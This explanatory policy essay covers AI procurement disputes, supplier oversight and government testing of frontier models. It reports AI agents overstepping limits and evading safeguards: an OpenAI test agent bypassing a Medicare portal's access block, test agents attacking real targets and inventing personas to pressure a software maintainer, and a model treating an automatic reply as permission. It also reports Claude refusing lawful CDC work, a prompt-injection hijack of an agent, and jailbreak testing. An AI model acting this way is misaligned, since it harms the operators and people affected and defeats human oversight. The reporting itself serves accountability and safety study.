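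The different readings also help explain why the judges disagreed about whether earlier notice would have mattered. Judge Lin was looking at a memorandum about remote interference, a misunderstanding Anthropic could have corrected in one meeting if the Pentagon had disclosed its reasons before acting. Other judges saw the danger as Anthropic training Claude to refuse some work. They understandably thought earlier notice would have changed nothing, since the company had said this itself and had little to correct.

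The rulings conflict more directly on free speech. Judge Lin relied on Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same restrictions had been in place for two years without alarm, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. She also noted that the government had kept discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model useful in cybersecurity. The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in private. It also pointed out that it had kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which it might not have done if it wanted to punish speech. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim.

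Both courts said they owed the government deference on national security, but they applied it differently. Judge Lin held that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of a reason to suspect sabotage. At the hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In their ruling, they treated balancing the risks of a new technology as part of Hegseth's job.

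Henderson disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The objection is especially strong for AI, because frontier developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. If that training counts as manipulation, whether a rival is treated the same way depends more on the Secretary's judgement than on the statute. The majority's supporters can answer that the law's wording is broad and that Congress can narrow it.

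### The CDC refusals

A model's training can interfere with government work even when no one intends harm. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC studies dangerous diseases, and its routine questions can resemble requests that a model for the general public is trained to refuse.

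In the California case, the government repeatedly cited this episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Judge Lin gave it little weight because the CDC had not been using Claude Gov, Anthropic had worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing showed that the CDC suspected malice or carelessness or was unhappy with the solution. She was surely right that the episode proves nothing about sabotage.

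The incident is better evidence for the concern that prevailed in the appeals court. If motive does not matter, a well-meant refusal counts too, because it can still stop an agency from doing lawful work. The repair also took time. Anthropic was still telling Michael during the contract negotiations that the problem was "almost resolved". Researchers might be able to tolerate such a delay, but a unit under attack could not.

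Even so, the CDC's experience is limited evidence about the Pentagon. Anthropic had made Claude Gov for national security work, and the Pentagon tested it on the tasks it was meant to perform. Anthropic says that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, its government customers gave only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this. Judge Lin's ruling reports no case in which Claude Gov refused a military task. The refusals therefore establish that training can obstruct a public body, but not how often it would obstruct the Pentagon.

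### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January instruction applied to all the department's AI contracts, so if officials followed it, any developer signing a new one would have had to accept "any lawful use". OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

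That agreement seems to have included some protection in software. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei mentioned a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. He called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying about the issues. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his description is not neutral. Judge Lin did not examine the agreement itself.

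A contract can permit every lawful use while the model, or a filter in front of it, still refuses some lawful requests. The customer is then under a limit much like the one it rejected in the contract, and an officer may discover it only when a request fails. If the safety layer cannot refuse a lawful request, it adds little to what the law already forbids. To find out whether lawful requests can be refused, the Pentagon would have to test the whole system as well as read the contract.

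Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google opposed its exclusion. They filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, acting in a personal capacity.

### Taking Claude out

Agencies that used Claude as a separate chatbot could drop it quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. A veterans' hospital that relied on Claude to summarise records would have lost it because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance, even if it was working well.

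Removing Claude was harder where it was part of a larger system. The health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it did not yet have a full list of either. Trade associations told the federal court for the Northern District of California that contractors had no clear guidance on products that Claude had helped to produce. A contractor can disconnect a model in an afternoon, but it may have no record of which parts of its software a programmer wrote with Claude's help. Some contractors faced having to re-engineer the products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration.

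The Pentagon gave itself the longest time to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth required the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, and in early March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by the start of September. On 25 September, Associated Press reported that the appeals court's decision allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude, so the work was apparently unfinished more than three weeks after the deadline. The litigation may explain some of the delay.

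According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by demanding six more months of service from a company it called a security risk and forbade other contractors to use. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that a sudden withdrawal would have been more dangerous than a gradual one, but it would then be admitting how much it had come to depend on Claude. The reply is also hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic might interfere at any moment, since a company planning sabotage would have had six months' notice.

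### Where the litigation stands

Judge Lin's ruling and the appeals court's can both remain in effect for now. Lin first blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic, and she held that civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut off the company on Trump's orders. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. It could still choose another supplier by ordinary means, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

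The exclusion under § 4713 has stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a conflict. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Since the September ruling, the Pentagon has been able to keep removing Claude from its own systems and barring its use in contractors' work for the department.

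On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to hear the case again. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, and the court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20 November. A separate appeal against Judge Lin's March order had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the Washington court ruled.

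## Who can see the risk when AI affects critical infrastructure?

The Pentagon knew that it was using Claude, and its staff tested each new version. A minister responsible for critical infrastructure (systems such as water, power and payments whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy) often knows much less, because the operators buy their own technology. An operator can also be harmed by an AI system it never bought, if someone else's model breaks into its network or finds a flaw in its software. The operator has no contract with that model's developer and may not know there is a risk to ask about.

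### What operators should ask their vendors

Operational technology means programmable systems that act on the physical world. At a water company, these include the controllers that open valves and the screens on which staff watch the pumps. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine security agencies from seven countries published that December, gives advice on adding AI to such systems. CISA is the US agency that helps protect infrastructure from cyberattack.

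These plants have used simple AI for years, mostly to predict when equipment will fail. Language models usually run on the company's business network, further from the machinery, where they may process data copied from the plant. The agencies want to keep language models out of safety decisions because the models can produce plausible but false information. But vendors increasingly build AI into plant devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. A water company that replaces an old controller could therefore acquire an AI system without intending to.

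The agencies give the example of a fictional operator that wants 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails. They advise operators to find out how many false alarms such a system raises for each real fault. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators, of which 10 will fail next month. If the system catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the healthy ones, it will raise about 59 alarms, of which 50 will be false. Engineers could learn to ignore the system even though the vendor could truthfully advertise that it detects 90 percent of failures.

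The table lists what the agencies think operators should demand.

| Demand | What the operator gains |
|---|---|
| Contract terms that give explicit details of AI features | It knows which of its products contain AI |
| A list of software components, and where any AI model comes from and runs | It can tell whether a fault discovered elsewhere affects it |
| Notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act wrongly | It learns of failures before they reach its own plant |
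| Limits on the vendor's use of operating data | Sensitive details of the plant stay out of training |
| The option to run on site or without a constant connection | Outsiders have fewer ways in, and the product works when the connection fails |
| Control over switching AI features on and off | It can return to older methods |

A failure report would help the hospital official most. A notice that the AI gave improper advice comes close to that, but a vendor that rents its model from another company may again be unable to provide such a notice. The water company can learn from the list of components which model is in a pump, but not how often that model is wrong.

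Much of the agencies' other advice reduces how much an operator needs to know about the AI system. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant to the system without giving it standing access to the plant's network. They also want a person to approve important actions, and the plant to return to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI's performance drops below a set level. A water company that follows this advice can withstand a bad recommendation without understanding why the model made it. However, it gives up some of the savings, and its engineers have to keep practicing running the pumps by hand so that they can take over from the system.

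All of this is voluntary. A large power company may have the bargaining power to get these terms from its vendors, but a small water utility probably doesn't. Even if every operator got these terms, the knowledge would stay with them. A minister who wanted to know how many water companies relied on the same model would still have to ask each one.

### How financial supervisors reach the suppliers

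European financial supervisors can examine a technology company because banks depend on it, even though the company is not a bank. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied in the European Union since January 2025, gives them this power.

Banks and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets collected these registers and then assessed which suppliers were critical. Their criteria included how much harm a supplier's failure would do and how easily its customers could replace it. A supplier has six weeks to object before the authorities make a final decision, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* The authorities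 published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025.

The registers are valuable in themselves because they show how many banks rely on the same supplier. A bank knows its own suppliers but not how many of its rivals share them, so no single bank can see that a failure at one company would stop half the country's payments. A common supervisor also avoids the free riding that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

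Once the authorities have designated a supplier, they can demand documents, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate with their investigations, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. They cannot order the supplier to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the supplier. Few suppliers would want to risk this, but supervisors would also be reluctant to do it when many banks could not do without the supplier.

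The EU's list of critical technology providers to the financial sector includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. None is listed because it develops a frontier model, and OpenAI and Anthropic are absent. Google trains Gemini, so one frontier developer is partly within the supervisors' reach, but they oversee its cloud service. They mainly check whether that service is secure and how quickly it would recover from a failure. Wrongful loan refusals by a bank's AI system are a different problem, because the system may be running perfectly from the cloud company's point of view.

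Designation also comes late because supervisors act once many financial firms already depend on a supplier, and a model can spread through the industry faster than supervisors respond. If banks use a model through a cloud company, supervisors who rely on the registers may focus on the cloud company and overlook the developer.

The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and the Bank of England and two other regulators then oversee them. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025. A year later, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in financial services, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies the sector depends on.

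### Who got to use Claude Mythos Preview?

Supervising an operator's suppliers does not protect it from a model it does not use. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Almost every bank, hospital and power company relies on these programs, and anyone with a similar model could find and exploit the same flaws.

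Anthropic offered the model to a limited group of organisations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model. The partners Anthropic named on 7 April included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, several security and hardware companies, and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

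The choice makes sense as engineering. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it protects every hospital that installs the update, whereas a hospital with access to Mythos could do little except report the flaw to Microsoft. But the choice also let a private company decide which institutions would learn of the danger first. A bank outside the group had to ask Anthropic for access or wait for the repairs, and so did its supervisor.

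Governments also had to deal with Anthropic. The company said it had been discussing the model with US officials, and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model. Devdiscourse's *Australia Joins Forces with Anthropic to Tackle Cybersecurity Challenges* reports that Australia's government arranged to work with Anthropic on cybersecurity after the model's release. No law required Anthropic to offer the model to any of these governments when it began sharing it with companies.

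Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework *Policy Advisory* warned government agencies of a "vulnerability storm", in which frontier AI would make old systems and known weaknesses more dangerous. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the advisory said that agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should fix long-neglected basics instead. This is good advice for an agency that still runs an outdated website, because it can switch the site off without Mythos.

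It is less helpful for judging how urgent the work is. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), issued in June by the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could be out of date within months. Officials have described the change very differently. According to iTnews, the May advisory was about attack times falling from days to hours. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, later claimed that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The two descriptions may refer to different measures, but an agency deciding whether to replace a system this month or next year could not base its plans on both.

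### The Medicare portal

One of the systems not yet replaced was an old website where researchers and academics looked up aggregated statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In June 2026, while testing an unreleased model, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When the website blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and reached files that were not public.

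In November, at a senator's request, Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The table is based on the account of those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and gives dates in eastern Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (still 18 June in the United States) | The agent reaches non-public files |
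| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the website offline |
| 17 September | They brief the office of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher |
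| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but the agent did reach information including aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files.

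The delay is more worrying. News of the intrusion took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days. It then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and the government took the last nine to pass the news upwards. Services Australia took the website offline on the day it confirmed the flaw, so it could probably have done so weeks earlier if OpenAI had written in August. In the meantime, anyone else could have used the flaw without an account or a password.

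Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but he now thought it better to share even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without the email. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said his colleagues saw a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. That would explain why they reported a break-in at a national government to a general inbox.

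The government's nine days are harder to blame on OpenAI. Services Australia's staff reasonably focused on confirming and repairing the flaw, and they classed its impact as low. Yet they had not told the AI Safety Institute, the public body most likely to understand why an agent would do this. On 19 September someone in Gallagher's office asked whether they had, and suggested contacting the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised". Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the incident before they did. The agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything without government agreement, so for a few days each side was considering how to control what the public heard.

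### What the inquiry has added

The known extent of the incident grew after the first announcement. In September officials named three other public bodies whose websites the agent had visited, and Marles said the visits appeared to be "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. The documents released in November describe the agent trying and failing to get non-public data from one of the three bodies, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare website. Marles may have been right that the agent obtained only public information from the institute, but few people would consider its attempt to get non-public data normal.

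Australian officials could check some of OpenAI's account themselves. After the company's email arrived, Services Australia searched its logs (records of what people and programs do on a computer) to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. But the logs were useful only after someone had told the agency to look.

A full search has to happen inside the companies. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing past tests, after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the review reaches back to November 2025. Information Age reports that it covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the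 committee that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar case in Australia. That may well be right, but the committee had no transcripts of its own to check the claim against.

OpenAI's practice has since improved. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, the warning took about 12 weeks. But this improvement rests on only one case. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that notification was at their discretion, and that both would welcome a law requiring it. The government plans to introduce one in 2027.

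Nobody is likely to be punished for the Medicare intrusion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, says the federal police told the inquiry that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The agency that could have reported one had learned of the incident from the company that caused it.

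The United States was in a similar position. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents probed US government sites during the summer, and that the company paused training of its latest models hours later. The disclosure is not evidence that the agents got into the sites or reached anything secret. Again, the public learned of the probing from OpenAI. If American agencies had noticed the probing on their own, they had not announced it.

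### The Exchange Online intrusion

In 2023 a government customer discovered an intrusion that its supplier had missed. Hackers whom American officials linked to China got into email accounts on Exchange Online, the service Microsoft runs for governments and companies. They read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

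The State Department noticed the attack on its mail on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. It had paid for a more expensive licence that included logs of each time someone opened a message, and its staff had written an alert to flag unusual patterns in those logs. An agency with the standard licence would not have had them, so a customer's ability to see an attack on its own mail depended on which licence it had bought. Microsoft later made more of these logs available at no extra cost.

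The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft itself had not detected the intrusion and still did not know how the hackers had obtained the digital key they used. It published a probable explanation in September 2023 and did not correct it until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft knew far more about its service than any customer did, but customers could not tell from its public statement that it lacked the most important fact, how the key was obtained.

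The comparison with Medicare is limited because the hackers were spies who meant to steal mail, while OpenAI's agent was an experiment that went wrong. In both cases, though, the outcome depended on whether somebody at the affected agency was watching the logs. The State Department had records and an alert, and found the hackers itself, while Services Australia had records but learned of the agent from an email, 12 weeks late. Good logs and a few well-chosen alerts would help an operator against both hostile hackers and stray AI agents, and the operator can set them up without a developer's permission.

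An operator cannot tell from its logs why an agent acted as it did, or how many other organisations it visited. Somebody with authority has to question the company to find out, as the Board questioned Microsoft. Australia's government had its own departments and agencies review the Medicare incident, and in November it accepted all 18 of their recommendations. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so other operators cannot use the findings to learn what to look for. By then the United States had lost its own investigators, because the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were examining intrusions into American telephone companies.

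## What can government testing institutes find out?

The Cyber Safety Review Board started work only after an intrusion, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, often before the public can use them. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both institutes employ specialists who can attack a model in ways the official at the veterans' hospital could not. Because the testers are shared, every agency can use their results if it learns of them.

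### Two institutes without legal powers

Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* noted in September 2025 that AISI had no statutory powers and that the government had not produced its promised law for frontier developers. More than a year later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said in 2026 that CAISI's duties had no basis in statute either, and that nobody in the federal government or at the companies had to act on its findings.

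| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Yearly funding | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small |
| Developers with voluntary agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | The same four and xAI |
| Publication | Continues | The administration stopped it in June 2026 |

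The range for AISI's funding comes from two comparisons with CAISI, its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, but it counts the loan as well as the $10 million, so the two ratios imply nearly the same budget for AISI.

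Money limits whom CAISI can hire. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If one specialist cost $500,000 a year, including computing, a $10 million budget would pay for 20 of them and nothing else. A bill before Congress would raise the budget to $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

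Kratsios suggested that experts could come for "tours of duty". Both institutes already draw on people from outside the ordinary civil service. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as its interim director. Short appointments would bring in people who know how developers currently work. But testers who expect to return to the industry may not want to offend a future employer.

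In the United States a background in industry has also become a political problem. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that this could let politics alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring CAISI more influence and money.

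### What the developers agree to

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements cover tests before a model's public release and assessments afterwards, and developers "may" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions help testers distinguish what a model cannot do from what it refuses to do. The word "may" seems to leave the choice to developers, but Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes the deal as calling for them to supply such versions.

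OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation. The removal made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had promised.

### One evaluation from start to finish

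AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to a limited group of companies, is a good example of government testing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test, and an incident report that AISI published later that year explains more of its usual method.

The developer first gives AISI access to a version of the model. AISI normally runs cyber tests with the developer's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

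AISI's staff then build a simulated network, which they call a "cyber range", for the model to attack. The one in this test, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The software runs on virtual machines that separate the model from AISI's own systems.

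The staff tell the model to attack and let it work alone. In this test it had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). AISI records every step, so it can tell how far a failed attempt got. Software scans the transcripts, and specialists read the important parts. AISI can then discuss the results with the developer, which may include some of them in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. AISI may also publish its own account.

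By the end of the test, AISI knows a great deal about how this version of the model behaved on this network. Anthropic does not have to show AISI its training data for the test, so AISI cannot trace a new ability to the material or training method that produced it. AISI also cannot tell how the model will behave after Anthropic trains it further or changes the filters around it.

Systems that a company uses only internally are even harder for a government to see. A test of the version meant for customers would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Medicare intrusion. AISI has some access to internal systems, and in July 2026 it described attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their own models. But it can test only the internal systems that companies tell it about and let it access.

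### How well can the models attack?

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. It got through an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network was easier to attack because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

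Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier version's score. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled. If two versions each had a 45 percent chance of success, their scores over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it.

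A model can become noticeably more capable without getting a new name. A hospital or ministry that relied on AISI's April figures would have been using results for an older version.

By December AISI had harder tests, but models soon solved those too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. With 95 percent confidence, 12 successes in 12 attempts put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate above about 78 percent.

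AISI disclosed a flaw in the test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The test therefore measured what the models could do from inside a network, and is much weaker evidence of whether they could have broken in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

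### Do the models stay within their instructions?

A model that is good at attacking networks is more worrying if it also attacks targets nobody asked it to attack. AISI learned about this behaviour partly by accident in July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents acted outside the test, against real people and organisations.

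AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst of these, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. It misconfigured some of its instructions, so the agents wrongly believed they could not solve the task by the intended route. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. AISI also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed only on 28 July, when a general security alarm flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped everything within about an hour.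 OpenAI took far longer to notice its agent's visit to Medicare, but AISI, a government laboratory, had made a similar mistake.

AISI then studied this kind of behaviour in a simulation. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the cyber classifiers off, and watched for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

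Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a human. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

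These percentages do not predict how often Astra would do this for a customer. OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block such attacks. Astra may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI calls the main limitation of its results. Models can be good at noticing such signs. In an experiment AISI described in April, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and part of its research history.

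OpenAI, by contrast, reported that in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions that nobody wanted. Both findings can be true, since a model might be more careful with a customer's files and less careful when trying to win a hacking challenge. A buyer who had seen only OpenAI's figures would not have known that Astra might be less careful in hacking challenges.

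### Did the results change a release or a purchase?

OpenAI released Astra anyway. According to the software security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI had AISI's findings in time to include them in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement. OpenAI's investigation had placed the model at its own "critical" level for cyber risk, and OpenAI decided which safeguards that level required. It may have strengthened some of them because of AISI's work, but outsiders cannot tell.

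There is little sign that government tests decided the other releases. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when AISI published its results. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks before the public learned its Zero Energy results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers got one with stricter safeguards.

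In 2026 the US administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but apparently for reasons other than test results. CAISI seems to have tested the model concerned only days before it went offline, and Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders were fighting over.

Tests have had a clearer effect on faults that a developer could repair. In July 2025 CAISI's specialists examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. They found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. They combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, and the resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*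 (2025) presents the case as an example of outside testing that made its products safer, and any company has reason to want such flaws found before criminals find them.

AISI has also measured how long its staff need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The staff still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

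Other parts of government also use AISI's results. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy by urging organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and take old systems offline. AISI wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and he cited the letter when calling for an international agreement on AI, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

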